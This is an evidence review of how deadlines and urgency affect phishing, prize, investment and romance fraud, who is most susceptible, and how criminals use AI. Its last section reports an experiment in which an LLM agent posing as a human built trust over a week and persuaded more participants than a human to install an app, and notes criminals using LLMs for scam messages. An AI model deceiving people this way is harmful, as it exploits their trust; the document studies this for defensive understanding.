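This is about 20 times the first figure. The urgent emails would have to do about 16 points better or worse than the others for chance to be an unlikely explanation. We would learn about as much about urgency from the whole exercise as from a study of 140 people who each received a different email. Writing more emails would improve the exercise, but sending the same nine to another million employees would hardly help.

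A standard deviation of 10 points is plausible. Sommestad and Karlzén cite figures from the security company Cofense showing that the success rate of a fake online order rose from 4.4% in the first quarter of 2018 to 18.4% in the second. A change in the season or in the participating organisations might therefore be mistaken for an effect of wording.

The same problem affects the simulation at the financial institution, which used only one email for each combination of tactics, and the Baltimore study, which used three emails in total. It also affects Raywood-Burke and colleagues' average gain of 5.3 points. If each of the five pairs of emails counts as one observation, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −17 to +27 points, so the average for emails on other subjects could easily be zero.

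### Studies with many different emails

A better approach is to study many messages. *Quantifying Persuasion* (Lawall, 2025) examined 300 phishing samples from ten types of attack. Scarcity was the most common tactic but did not significantly predict whether the attack succeeded, while liking and authority did. Scarcity covers more than deadlines, so this result does not isolate the effect of deadlines. A tactic that appears in most messages is also hard to evaluate, because there are few messages without it for comparison. Nobody assigned the tactics at random, so the attacks that used scarcity may have differed in other ways.

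Rajivan and Gonzalez (2018), in *Creative Persuasion*, paid 105 people to play a scammer and write eight phishing emails each. Another 340 people then dealt with these emails alongside genuine ones. Emails that set a deadline were no more successful than others, but an authoritative tone and the form of a routine notification predicted success. The writers were amateurs who chose their own tactics. They were given random feedback on whether an email had persuaded anyone, so they couldn't learn which deadlines were convincing. An experienced criminal may use urgency more effectively.

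Deadlines could still work despite the results of these two studies, but a large effect of urgency in most phishing emails should have been visible across this many messages.

### The same deadline can persuade one reader and warn another

Even a perfectly controlled experiment could find a small average effect because urgency has opposite effects on different readers. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) collected people's comments on spear phishing emails written by an LLM. Of the comments that counted urgency or pressure for or against an email, 52.4% were positive and 47.6% negative. One participant said a 48-hour deadline made the email more believable, while another asked why pressure was needed. People's explanations may not match what they would do, but these fit the mixed results well.

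Hydari and colleagues followed 19,341 university employees through 17 simulated phishing campaigns. Employees who clicked in one campaign were more likely to click in the next, particularly when both emails used similar persuasion cues. The researchers attribute most repeat clicking to stable differences between employees. Someone who has clicked on one urgent email may be more likely than average to click on another.

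The studies also measure different outcomes. Clicking is quick and easy to undo, whereas the students who disclosed their secret code broke a signed agreement. In the field experiments that Sommestad and Karlzén reviewed, about 24% of people clicked on a link and 21% provided a password, but only 2% ran a program. A deadline could make more people take an easy first step without making more of them go further. It could also make the same people act sooner, which a click count at the end of two weeks would miss.

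### How large is the effect?

Sommestad and Karlzén combined 145 measurements from field experiments in a meta-analysis and found an average response rate to phishing emails of 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 24%. Almost all the variation between the measurements came from real differences between the experiments rather than chance.

They also estimated that established deceptive tactics, such as appeals to authority or urgency, multiply the response rate by 2.6. That would raise the average from 21% to 55%, an implausibly large effect for a deadline alone. The estimate comes from eight paired comparisons and combines urgency with other tactics, which only two studies had addressed explicitly. None of the 48 reviewed papers described registering its design in advance, so researchers may also have left disappointing results unpublished.

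In the studies that tested urgency more directly, its effect ranged from more than doubling the disclosure rate, under the assumed 15% baseline, to no benefit. The experiment with the secret code deserves weight because it measured a real outcome, but it used only one story. Raywood-Burke and colleagues used five stories and found a modest average gain, which disappeared when the email already used authority or scarcity. Together with the null results from larger collections of emails, this evidence is consistent with an average increase of a few percentage points, such as from a 21% response rate to perhaps 25%, but also with no average increase.

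The effect could be much larger for a particular email, in either direction, as the results for pay and surveys suggest. The choice of story probably matters more. When Sommestad and Karlzén compared different scams sent to similar people, the more successful one fooled 5.9 times as many. This ratio overstates the typical difference, because they always divided the higher rate by the lower. The supposed sender can matter just as much. In one experiment they cite, 72% of people fell for a phishing email that seemed to come from someone they knew, compared with 16% when the sender seemed to be a stranger.

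## What part does urgency play in prize, investment and romance fraud?

Most phishing experiments end with a click, but prize, investment and romance fraud continue until the victim has sent money, often several times. A deadline could therefore matter at one stage of the fraud and not at another. Deadlines are common in prize letters, but experiments haven't shown that they make people more willing to respond. In romance-baiting, scammers typically spend weeks building trust before they rush the victim.

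### Prize letters with and without a deadline

The most direct test is in *Call to Claim your Prize* (Wood, Liu and colleagues, 2018). The researchers modelled a letter on 25 real ones from active investigations in the Los Angeles area. It told readers that they had won a prize and should ring an "activation number" to claim it. Each of 211 adults read one of four versions and rated how likely they were to call, from 1 to 7. Two versions gave a deadline of 30 September 2015, and the other two urged readers to claim the prize "as soon as possible". The versions also differed in whether the sender claimed to have got the reader's details from well-known shops or an unnamed vendor.

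Willingness to call did not differ significantly between the four versions (F(3, 207) = 1.47, p = .223). If the wording made no difference, chance would produce gaps at least this large about 22% of the time. Almost half of the participants expressed some willingness to call, more than the 5–10% the researchers had expected. Sixty-one percent of participants noted that the letter might be a scam.

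However, the contrast between the letters was weak. "As soon as possible" is also a cue to hurry, perhaps a stronger one than a date that could be weeks away. No letter left out timing or let readers take as long as they liked. Wood and colleagues suspected that a stronger cue, such as a 24-hour limit, might have had an effect. Participants also had no real prize to lose by missing the deadline.

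In a second experiment, Wood and colleagues gave 291 adults the letter with the deadline and the shop names, and randomly varied the fee for activating the prize. Average willingness to call was 3.19 with no fee, 2.48 with a $5 fee and 2.39 with a $100 fee. This suggests that the rating scale wasn't the problem, since it could detect a change of about 0.7 points in groups of roughly 100 people. Replacing "as soon as possible" with a date probably made less difference than adding a fee.

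In both experiments, people who saw larger benefits and smaller risks in the offer were more willing to call. Wood and colleagues conclude that people weigh risk against reward and pay little attention to the scammer's persuasion tactics. But participants rated the risks and benefits after saying whether they would call, so some may have adjusted their ratings to justify their answer. The researchers also varied how risky or beneficial the offer seemed only indirectly, through the fee.

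In a follow-up study, *Why comply?*, Wood, Hengerer and colleagues (2023) varied the size of the reward as well as the fee. The fee again made people less willing to respond. How people judged the risks and benefits also depended on how much control they expected to have over later dealings with the sender. Someone who expects to be able to back out later may see little harm in a first phone call, with or without a deadline.

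Klapatch, Hanoch and colleagues (2022), in *Consumers’ response to mass market scam solicitations*, used real scam letters, which vary much more. They sorted 215 letters into four types using cluster analysis, a statistical method that groups similar items. Then they randomly assigned 281 adults to read one typical letter each. A letter of the type with the most words about emotion and scarcity interested 6% of its readers, and none intended to pay the fee. A plain, businesslike letter of the type with little emotion or scarcity interested 22%, and 6% intended to pay.

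These results don't show that scarcity puts people off. On average, the two types of letter differed by less than half a standard deviation in their share of scarcity words, but by about 2.5 standard deviations in their share of joyful words. The letters also offered different prizes for different fees, and each type was represented by a single letter.

The difference between the letters is also less certain than the abstract suggests. The abstract reports differences in people's intention to send money, but the test across the four letters was not significant (p = .16). Interest differed significantly only after the researchers reduced the seven-point scale to "interested" or "not interested". Still, the study found no evidence that the more pressing letter worked better.

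### Victims, letters and a mailed test disagree

Psychologists at the University of Exeter wrote *The psychology of scams* (2009) for the Office of Fair Trading, then Britain's consumer regulator. They interviewed victims, analysed the wording of real scams, mailed out imitation ones and compared the results.

Some of the victims blamed a lack of time. One recalled scammers saying the deadline had already passed but they would allow a little longer as a favour. With more time, this person would have made more enquiries. Another said, "If I'd taken time, I would've thought myself out of it."

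Other interviews don't fit this explanation. One victim had deleted the same message every other day for a long time before responding out of curiosity. Another didn't mention the offer to a husband who would have called it foolish. Some people suspected the offer was worthless but treated the payment as a cheap gamble on a large prize. A longer deadline would probably not have helped people who were avoiding advice or knowingly gambling.

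The scammers' own material seems to give only limited support to victims' reports of feeling rushed. Of 583 scam letters, emails and web pages, 97% contained words that suggested scarcity, but this category included claims that an offer was unique as well as time limits. The word "deadline" was among the 20 most widespread words in only one of the ten types of scam, international sweepstakes. Honest advertisers also use limited offers, and the researchers didn't compare the scams with genuine advertisements. Scammers also copy earlier scams, so a tactic could remain common without being effective.

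For the mailed test, the researchers sent 10,000 imitation prize letters, each with a questionnaire. They varied the size of the prize, how official the letter looked and whether it contained emotional appeals, but not the deadline. They received 947 usable replies. The least pressing version, with a modest prize, no official markings and no emotional appeal, drew 148 replies. The other seven versions drew between 109 and 128 each. These differences were not statistically significant. Returning a questionnaire to researchers also differs greatly from sending money to a scammer.

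| Evidence | Size of the prize | Official appearance or trust | Deadlines and scarcity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews with 25 people who lost money | Related words in every interview | Related words in every interview | Some victims said they felt rushed |
| 583 scam communications | Related words in 97% | Related words in 97% | Related words in 97% |
| 10,000 imitation letters | No significant effect on replies | No significant effect on replies | Not tested |

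The interviews and letters therefore differ most clearly from the mailed test on prizes and authority. Victims talked about both and scammers used both, but neither reliably brought in more replies in the test. The researchers point out that victims may mention whatever tactics are common, even if other tactics would have worked on them equally well. The interviews and letters agree on deadlines. Wood and colleagues describe their own null result as consistent with this research, but the mailed test can't confirm or contradict it on deadlines.

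The mailing also gives a reason to be cautious about experiments in which people know from the start that the scam isn't real. In half of the envelopes, recipients saw the researchers' explanation first. These people said they would be more willing to respond to a larger prize, although the effect was mostly among those who had responded to scams before. Among recipients who saw the imitation scam first, the size of the prize had no overall effect on stated willingness. Everyone in the experiments by Wood and colleagues knew they were in a study, so perceived benefits may have less influence in real life.

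Questionnaires from the same research also suggest that victims do not always act without thinking. People who had fallen for a scam, or nearly had, reported putting more effort into assessing it than non-victims did. The researchers suggest that non-victims often throw a scam away at a glance, whereas victims become drawn in. Victims also agreed more than non-victims with statements about almost every kind of influence, including scarcity, which did not distinguish the two groups any better than the other kinds did.

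Fischer, Lea and Evan (2013), in *Why do individuals respond to fraudulent scam communications and lose money?*, report similar interviews, questionnaires and a mailed test. They found that people who had complied with scams differed from others mainly in their response to very large rewards, their positive emotions about winning, their reliance on signs of authority and their self-confidence. Urgency was not among these main differences. But the article appears to draw on the same research as the 2009 report, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

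### Investment fraud combines many tactics

Recordings of sales pitches don't depend on victims' memories. The NASD Foundation, the educational arm of a US securities regulator, commissioned the *NASD Investor Fraud Study* (2006), which analysed undercover tapes of fraudsters and found that they adapted each pitch to the victim's psychological profile. The 128 recorded conversations contained an average of 8.6 persuasion tactics each, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Researchers Study How Con Artists Fool Victims* (2006).

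It is hard to tell how much any one tactic contributed, as with phishing emails that combine a threat with a deadline. If fraudsters also save deadlines for people who seem likely to give in to them, comparing pitches with and without deadlines would exaggerate the effect of deadlines.

The researchers believed that the combination of tactics puts victims in a "psychological haze" that weakens their normal ability to resist. This is plausible, but tapes of what the fraudster says can't show what the listener is thinking. Testing it would require varying the number of tactics while keeping the offer the same.

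Victims in the Office of Fair Trading interviews describe two ways sellers use time pressure. One is the familiar claim that now is the time to invest and that anyone who waits will miss out. The other is subtler and makes the seller seem indifferent. One victim recalled an almost casual scammer who would gladly take the money but said that late cheques would be returned. Such a deadline could rush the victim and also make the offer look genuine, because a seller who turns money away doesn't seem desperate for it.

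Other sellers took their time. One victim said that a call from a stranger offering a great deal would never have worked. This victim had signed up for something, phoned with questions and received answers over two or three months. Some victims also knew a lot about the field the scammers claimed to be investing in, which made them more confident in their judgement. Over several months, a seller can answer objections, which a caller who demands money at once can't do.

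More recent interviews also suggest that urgency is only part of the explanation. In *Mental States*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2022) interviewed 17 victims of online fraud in China, some of whom had lost money in investment scams. They grouped the causes into psychological traits, experience, motivation, cognitive biases and emotional imbalance. Urgency is not one of the five, though emotional imbalance could include panic about a deadline. All the victims were aged 18 to 25, and many of the scams offered fake part-time jobs, so older investors might describe different causes.

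Some of these victims had begun to suspect the scammer but felt they had to go on believing because they had already lost so much. Economists use the term "sunk cost" for money that a person can't get back. A sunk cost shouldn't affect the next decision, but people often pay more in the hope of recovering it. For these victims, the pressure to act comes from the earlier payments, and the scammer may not need to state a deadline.

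### Romance-baiting starts slowly and becomes urgent

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how criminals organise romance-baiting. Between 2022 and 2025, the researchers interviewed 145 people who had worked in or around scam compounds in Southeast Asia, along with five victims. Most of the workers were survivors of human trafficking. The researchers divide the fraud into three stages, which they call Hook, Line and Sinker.

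In the Hook stage, workers contact large numbers of people, for example through a dating profile or a text that seems to have gone to the wrong number. They try to learn each person's age, job, family background, daily schedule and investment experience. The team uses these details to select people who have money and seem lonely, responsive and trusting, dropping those who have little money, rarely reply or keep expressing doubts. Workers encourage the rest to move to an encrypted app, where the original platform can't detect the scam.

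The Line stage lasts for weeks or months. Workers send frequent personal messages and become part of the target's daily routine. They pretend to share the target's interests and usually play someone attractive, wealthy and self-made. They gradually bring up their supposed skill at investing and suggest they could teach it. Asking for money at once would make little sense, because the target doesn't yet have a reason to trust the stranger's advice.

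Senior operators take over for the Sinker stage. They introduce the victim to a fake investment platform, where small investments soon appear to make a profit. The victim can often withdraw some real money at first, so someone who sensibly tests the platform before investing more will find that it pays out. Taking more time to decide doesn't help much if the scammers have arranged for the victim's checks to succeed.

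The operators introduce urgency after these early gains, using the fear of missing out to press the victim to make larger investments quickly. When the victim tries to withdraw the money, the operators invent fees, freeze the account or blame a system error. The reward scam then becomes a loss-threat scam, because the victim stands to lose both the savings already paid in and the profits shown on the screen.

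In the prize experiment, even a $5 fee made people less willing to ring about a prize from a stranger. A romance-baiting victim who has already invested $50,000 is in a very different position, and may see a $2,000 "withdrawal fee" as the only way to get the money back.

The screening also makes it hard to judge how well the late deadlines work. Suppose workers contact 10,000 people, 20 are still talking to them two months later, and ten of those 20 invest more in response to an urgent demand. The demand has worked on half of the people who received it, but on only 0.1% of the people the workers contacted. Its success depends on the weeks of selection and trust-building, and it might have failed with almost everyone if the workers had made it in their first message.

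Staffing gives a rough idea of how much of the work is patient conversation. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 people, 87% of the staff worked on the first two stages. The other 13% handled the extraction of money, as well as management, money laundering and technology. These figures measure labour rather than persuasive power. A short final stage could still be decisive, and insiders thought it so important that they left it to their most skilled operators.

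The evidence for the final stage is also weaker than 145 interviews would suggest, because 115 of the insiders were low-level workers who had to hand victims over before the extraction began. The other 30 included smugglers, money launderers and AI specialists as well as managers. The interviews are good evidence that urgency usually comes late, but they can't show how much it adds to victims' losses, because Gressel and colleagues had no way to compare victims who faced urgent demands with similar victims who didn't.

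Criminals already use LLMs to help write these conversations, and an LLM agent earned more trust than human partners in a week-long experiment by Gressel and colleagues. If AI scam agents make long conversations cheap, criminals could spend weeks on people they now drop for having too little money. More people would then reach the later stage, when urgent demands begin, even if the demands became no more persuasive.

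## Who is most susceptible?

Older people lose the most money to scams, but it isn't clear that they are more likely than younger people to comply once a scammer reaches them. A group's losses depend on how many of its members scammers reach, what share of those people comply, and how much each victim pays.

Older people can lose more money to scams than younger people even if scammers reach fewer of them and persuade a smaller share of those they reach. Suppose scammers reach 900 of every 1,000 people in their twenties, 5% of those comply, and each victim loses $400. The 45 victims lose $18,000 in total. If scammers reach 700 of every 1,000 people in their seventies, 4% of those comply, and each victim loses $1,000, the 28 victims lose $28,000. The reach and compliance rates are invented, but the losses per victim are close to the median amounts that people reported to the FTC in 2024. AARP,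 a US organisation for people over 50, gives these medians as about $417 for people in their twenties and $1,000 for people in their seventies.

### Complaints and losses by age

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) breaks down complaints about internet crime by age. Dividing losses by complaints gives the last column.

| Age | Complaints | Reported losses | Average loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
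| Under 20 | 31,254 | $67 million | $2,100 |
| 20–29 | 112,069 | $563 million | $5,000 |
| 30–39 | 153,293 | $1.7 billion | $11,100 |
| 40–49 | 167,066 | $3.0 billion | $17,700 |
| 50–59 | 124,820 | $3.7 billion | $29,600 |
| 60 and over | 201,266 | $7.7 billion | $38,500 |

Among people who gave their age, those aged 60 and over filed about a quarter of the complaints, which is roughly their share of the US population. They reported 46% of the losses.

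Different age groups encounter different scams, which only partly explains the gap in their losses. In investment fraud, the average loss rises from about $27,000 for people in their twenties to $137,000 for people in their fifties. Differences in savings probably explain much of this increase. Novak (2026), in *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans*, notes that Americans aged 62 to 80 hold about 51% of the country's wealth.

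Losses reported to the FTC by people aged 60 and over also rose steeply, from $600 million in 2020 to $3 billion in 2025. But the 6% of older victims who lost $100,000 or more accounted for 70% of the money, according to Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026). The total therefore reflects the losses of those 6,769 people more than those of a typical older victim. In 2024, the median loss for this age group was $900.

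The age ranking reverses if we count victims instead of dollars lost. The FTC (2025) found that, per capita, people aged 60 and over reported losing money less often in 2024 than people aged 18 to 59.

### What the complaints leave out

Most victims never complain to an agency. The FTC estimates that people aged 60 and over actually lost between about $13 billion and $119.5 billion in 2025. The top of that range is 40 times the reported figure, so the agency doesn't know how many losses go unreported. Many complaints also lack an age. According to AARP, people aged 50 and over reported losing $4.3 billion in 2025 and younger adults reported losing $2.3 billion, together less than half of the $15.9 billion total.

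Age groups also differ in what they report. According to *Five Fraud Stats From 2025*, 51% of complaints from people aged 19 and under disclosed a loss, compared with 21% of those from people aged 80 and over. These figures don't establish that teenagers are more susceptible, because older people who lose nothing may be more likely to complain than teenagers who lose nothing. Suppose the groups are equally susceptible, and scammers reach 100 people in each and take money from ten. If five victims in each group complain, along with five of the teenagers who lost nothing and 19 of the older people who lost nothing, a loss appears in 50% of the teenagers' complaints and 21% of the older group's.

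The FTC found that older adults filed far more reports than younger adults about scams they had spotted and avoided, and about 74% of older adults' reports mentioned no loss. Older adults may be better at avoiding losses, more willing to report attempts, or both.

Reports filed by relatives also distort the figures. In 2024, another person filed about 16% of the reports for people aged 80 and over, a far higher share than for any other age group. The median loss in those reports was $6,000, compared with $1,650 in all reports for that age group. A relative who discovers an emptied account will probably report it, but may never hear about a $200 loss.

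Complaints are even weaker evidence of whom scammers target. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) describes a poll in which 98% of Americans suspected that scammers had targeted them, and three in ten said they had lost money or information. Almost everyone encounters scams, then, but some people encounter them more often. PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says* cites an industry survey in which younger, affluent and college-educated people had the highest exposure. This survey is weak evidence, but it contradicts the common belief that scammers mainly target frail pensioners.

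Complaints about AI are even harder to interpret. People aged 60 and over filed 14% of the FBI complaints that mentioned AI, compared with 20% of all complaints. They may encounter fewer AI scams, or they may recognise fewer of them.

### Does susceptibility rise with age?

Field tests have generally found that older people are more susceptible to phishing, but laboratory studies disagree with one another. *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype* (Pehlivanoglu, Shoenfelt and colleagues, 2024) cites three. In one, older people were worse than younger people at telling phishing emails from safe ones. In another, by Sarno and colleagues, older people caught more of the phishing emails. In the third, young adults were more likely to give sensitive information to fake websites.

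Caution may explain part of the disagreement, since older people who flag more of everything will catch more scams even if their d′ is no higher. Judgement tasks also make people more suspicious, which may contribute to the disagreement.

Pehlivanoglu and colleagues used both methods on the same 182 people, aged 18 to 90. They sent two simulated phishing emails a day to each person's own inbox for 30 days without warning, and gave everyone a judgement task with 40 emails. Older people did worse on both. In the judgement task, the discrimination score fell by 0.008 per year of age, or 0.4 over 50 years. If the score is on the usual d′ scale, that is about twice the drop Jones and colleagues found under a time limit.

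The field result is harder to interpret because participants scored a point for each of three actions they took at least once: opening an email, clicking a link and submitting information. Someone who conscientiously opens every email therefore gains a point without doing anything very risky. Scores on the two tasks were only weakly correlated (−0.21), with one explaining about 4% of the variation in the other.

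The study also tested for APOE e4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. None of the participants had dementia. Among the 46 carriers, older people with poorer working memory did especially badly on both tasks, but the 136 non-carriers showed no such pattern. The agreement between the tasks is encouraging, but the researchers examined seven cognitive abilities and found this pattern for only one, with p-values of 0.036 and 0.042. With so few carriers spread over seven decades of age, the result could easily be due to chance, and it needs replication before anyone uses it to identify people at risk.

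Older people did slightly better in an earlier experiment. In *Phishing suspiciousness in older and younger adults* (2017), Gavett, Zhao and colleagues asked 193 people to browse four websites, two of which were fake. All 91 younger participants, most of them students, entered their login details on a fake site, as did 90 of the 102 participants aged 50 and over. Participants may have felt safer in the laboratory, though. Nearly half of the older group said they would have behaved differently at home, compared with 19% of the younger group.

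Since almost everyone had logged in, Gavett and colleagues instead tried to predict who would later say that a website had seemed suspicious. They used five tests of executive functioning, the mental skills involved in planning and decision-making. Only a pencil-and-paper maze test helped, and its relationship with suspicion depended on age group. Sixty-eight people reported a suspicion but only 12 refused to log in, so at least 56 of those who reported one had given their details to a fake site. They may have become suspicious only when asked about it afterwards. If they were already suspicious when they logged in, better detection alone would not have protected them.

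*Susceptibility to COVID-19 Scams* (Nolte, Hanoch and colleagues, 2021) found no significant age difference in how likely people were to respond to pandemic-related offers. The researchers showed 210 adults four scams and one genuine advertisement for a face mask. On a seven-point scale, the average likelihood of responding was 1.90 for people under 41, 2.20 for middle-aged people and 1.69 for people aged 65 and over. Older people also saw fewer benefits in the offers. But most participants had little interest in any of the offers, which leaves little room for age differences to show. The averages also include the genuine advertisement, so they partly measure willingness to buy a mask.

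These experiments involved little personal danger. Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023) came closer to a loss-threat scam by contacting 644 older adults about an account breach at a fictitious government agency. According to Wood and colleagues' summary, 16.4% complied and another 15.1% engaged without complying, so about half of those who engaged went on to comply. This is strong evidence that many older people are vulnerable to such a scam, but the study had no younger group, so it can't show whether they are more vulnerable than younger people.

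*The psychology of the internet fraud victimization of older adults*, a systematic review by Shang, Wu and colleagues (2022), found no evidence that older people are over-represented among victims of online fraud. Yet researchers blamed cognitive decline in more than 60% of the susceptibility studies it examined. Many of them may be explaining a difference in victimisation that doesn't exist. The field tests still give good reason to think that older people are somewhat more susceptible to phishing emails, because they record what people do in their own inboxes. They don't show that the same is true of phone, investment or romance scams.

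### Education, impulsivity and other predictors

Studies disagree on whether less educated people are more susceptible. In the fake-website experiment, each extra year of education multiplied the odds of being suspicious by about 1.8, although the 95% confidence interval runs from barely above 1 to about 3. In the prize-letter experiments, people with less education were more willing to call. But Nolte and colleagues found that better-educated people were slightly more willing to respond to their offers. A rise of one standard deviation in education went with a rise of 0.12 standard deviations in willingness, other things being equal (β = 0.12).

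Nolte and colleagues suggest that educated people have wider interests and so come across more scams. That could explain why they appear among real victims, but not this result, because every participant saw the same five offers.

General cognitive ability is more consistently related to susceptibility among older people. Shang and colleagues cite a study by Boyle and colleagues that found a correlation of −0.30, which would account for about 9% of the variation in susceptibility. The test of cognitive reflection in the experiment by Jones and colleagues explained about as much of the variation among students.

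Whether impulsivity predicts susceptibility depends on which kind researchers measure. Nolte and colleagues found the strongest relationship for "positive urgency" (β = 0.28), a personality trait that means acting rashly when in a good mood and has nothing to do with deadlines in a message. Acting without forethought, which sounds closer to what a scammer wants, did not predict willingness to respond. Rajagulasingam and Taylor found no relationship between impulsivity and accuracy in their judgement task.

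The evidence on loneliness comes mainly from victims and scammers. Fortune describes Simon, a widower who looked for companionship online and lost $800,000 to a fake partner. Romance-baiting teams select people who seem lonely, so lonely people could be over-represented among victims even if they were no easier to persuade. Shang and colleagues report a clearer link with depression, but depression can also follow a fraud, and a survey taken afterwards can't show which came first.

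Wood and colleagues also cite an FTC survey that linked serious negative life events in the previous two years to sweepstakes participation. This fits a view they attribute to the fraud researcher Marguerite DeLiema, that a person's current state of mind matters more than stable differences between people. Someone who would normally ignore a scam might answer it in the month after a funeral. If this view is right, a single questionnaire will miss many of the people at risk.

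Earlier victimisation was a weak predictor of willingness to respond in the COVID-19 study. The relationship was not significant on its own (β = 0.04), and was small after the researchers adjusted for the other variables (β = 0.10). However, Hydari and colleagues found that employees who clicked once tended to click again. Past victims may also attract more scammers. After Simon reported his loss, another scammer offered to help recover the money for a fee.

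The findings conflict on workload, as the eye-tracking experiment and the workplace studies showed, and also on gender. *Understanding the Role of Demographic and Psychological Factors in Users’ Susceptibility* (Kavvadias and Kotsilieris, 2025), a review of 27 studies, describes women as generally more cautious about phishing, but Gavett and colleagues cite an experiment by Sheng and colleagues in which women were less suspicious than men. The review concludes that results vary with the method.

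The best-replicated predictor is how people see the offer. In the COVID-19 study and all the prize-letter experiments, people who saw larger benefits and smaller risks were more willing to respond. But this is close to saying that people respond to offers they like, and it doesn't identify who will be vulnerable before the offer arrives.

### Victims of prize fraud and investment fraud

Complaints suggest that victims of prize fraud tend to be older than victims of investment fraud. Among people who gave the FBI their age, those aged 60 and over filed 54% of complaints about lotteries, sweepstakes and inheritances, but 28% of complaints about investments. In the FTC's figures for 2024, older adults were nearly three times as likely as younger adults to report losing money to a prize scam, but much less likely to report losing money to an investment scam.

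Older people still lose far more money to investment fraud than to prize letters. They reported losing $1.06 billion to investment fraud in 2025, up 42% from 2024, according to *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress* (Rijo, 2026). A retired person with a pension fund can lose more in one fake investment than hundreds of people lose to prize letters.

Experiments don't show that older people find prize letters more tempting. In one of the *Why comply?* experiments, age made no difference. In the other, younger participants were more willing to respond, as they were in the study by Klapatch and colleagues. Perhaps scammers write to and call older people more often, or older victims are more likely to keep paying after the first contact. The experiments also recruited participants online, which would miss many older people who deal mainly by post and telephone.

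Wealth probably also separates the two groups. Wood and colleagues cite research linking sweepstakes participation to lower housing wealth, while investment scammers need people with money to invest. For the Fortune article, reporters interviewed 58 cyberscam victims aged 32 to 90, including doctors, IT professionals and academics, as well as people struggling to make ends meet.

A single profile of fraud victims would average together people who have little in common. It would also change whenever scammers changed their methods. Older adults' reported losses to scams that began on social media rose almost ninefold between 2020 and 2024, and their personalities can't have changed enough in that time to explain the increase.

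### Does urgency harm some groups more than others?

There is very little evidence on whether urgency works better on some age groups than others. One of the *Why comply?* experiments compared a "hot" and a "cold" version of a prize letter among 293 people aged 19 to 83. The hot version presumably applied more emotional pressure, though not necessarily a tighter deadline. *Why comply?* reports no effect of age or of the version, and doesn't mention the hot letter working better on any age group. The average participant was under 38, so the experiment provides little evidence about people in their seventies or eighties.

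Oliveira and colleagues (2017) ran a field test closer to ordinary life, sending simulated phishing emails to 158 younger and older internet users over 21 days. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues later adapted the test. Younger people were most susceptible to scarcity, while older people were most susceptible to reciprocation, the feeling of owing someone a favour. This runs against the idea that older people are the easiest to rush, but it only ranks the tactics within each age group. It doesn't show that scarcity caught more younger people than older ones, and scarcity covers more than deadlines.

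Figures on real losses can't isolate the effect of urgency, though they can seem to contradict the previous point. In scams that tell people to move their money to keep it "safe", the number of older adults who reported losing $10,000 or more has quadrupled since 2020, according to the FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2025). These scams rely on an invented emergency, but also on a trusted name, a long phone call and a victim with savings.

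Scams that threaten a loss catch young people as well as old. Among FBI complaints that gave an age, people aged 60 and over filed 53% of those about technical support scams, while people under 30 filed 48% of those about extortion, which includes threats to publish sexual images. Each group may respond to the threat most relevant to its own life. The survey that PYMNTS cites found that nearly two-thirds of victims send money within 24 hours. This suggests haste, but doesn't show that a deadline caused it or at what age deadlines matter most.

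Detecting a difference in effect between groups would take a much larger experiment than detecting an average effect. Suppose a deadline raises clicking from 21% to 26%. A study would need about 2,300 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase. It would need about 9,000 to have the same chance of detecting that the increase was five percentage points larger among older people than younger people.

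## How well do AI agents deceive people, and how far do criminals use them?

In a handful of mostly small experiments, LLMs have usually deceived people about as well as trained humans, and in one case better. Criminals use LLMs heavily to write and translate messages, but there is little sign so far of AI agents running whole frauds. The experiments provide very little evidence about urgency, because they tested whether an AI could win trust or get a click, not whether rushing people helped.

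### Live conversations with an AI

Gressel and colleagues, who interviewed scam workers and described the stages of romance-baiting, also tested whether an LLM could do the trust-building. The researchers told 22 people that they would chat with two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, for a study of how people form relationships online. One partner was a human and the other was an LLM agent posing as a human. Both followed a plan based on real scammers' playbooks, but the chats stayed platonic. On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

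The LLM persuaded 46% of participants to install its app, and the human persuaded 18%. In questionnaires at the end of the week, participants also reported more trust in the LLM than in the human (p = 0.007 for the combined score). The gap was clearest for emotional trust (p = 0.004). The difference in perceived reliability could have been due to chance (p = 0.076).

With 22 participants, those percentages represent about ten people and four people. Everyone dealt with both partners, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many people installed both apps. If all four people who installed the human's app also installed the LLM's, then six installed only the LLM's and nobody installed only the human's. If the partners were equally persuasive, a split that uneven would occur about 3% of the time. If nobody installed both, then ten people installed only the LLM's app and four installed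 only the human's, and equally persuasive partners would produce a gap at least that large about 18% of the time. The result for compliance is therefore less certain than the result for trust.

The partners also recommended different apps, with different pretexts. The human suggested a puzzle game and the LLM a productivity app. Most participants came from a university community and may simply have had more use for a productivity app. Swapping the apps for half of the participants would have dealt with this problem.

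The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, who chatted as part of their normal work. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers have months of practice and that many are desperate because they work under threat. A skilled scammer might have done better than the recruits. But workers in scam compounds handle dozens of conversations at once, so they can't give each person much attention. Participants sent 70–80% of their messages to the LLM, and several praised it as attentive and caring. If the LLM succeeded because it was attentive, it might keep that advantage over an overworked scammer.

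Another ten people enrolled but withdrew because of the time involved or a lack of interest. Everyone chatted with both partners, so these withdrawals are less likely to favour one partner than if each person had chatted with only one. But they probably raise both compliance rates, because people who stay for a week of chatting are likely to be those who enjoy it. If all ten would have refused both requests, the rates would fall to about 31% for the LLM and 13% for the human.

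The researchers also required participants to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, whereas the target of a real scam can ignore the first message. And installing a free app is a much smaller step than investing savings. The experiment is good evidence that an LLM can keep up a friendly deception for a week, but we can't use it to predict how many people would lose money.

Some participants wondered whether the LLM was human, but nearly all of them decided that it was. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly picked which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. It may also be much easier to choose between two partners after learning that one is an AI than to become suspicious unprompted, just as people judge emails better when they know that a study is about phishing. Even people who recognise an AI may not recognise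 a scam, since many honest businesses also use AI to talk to customers.

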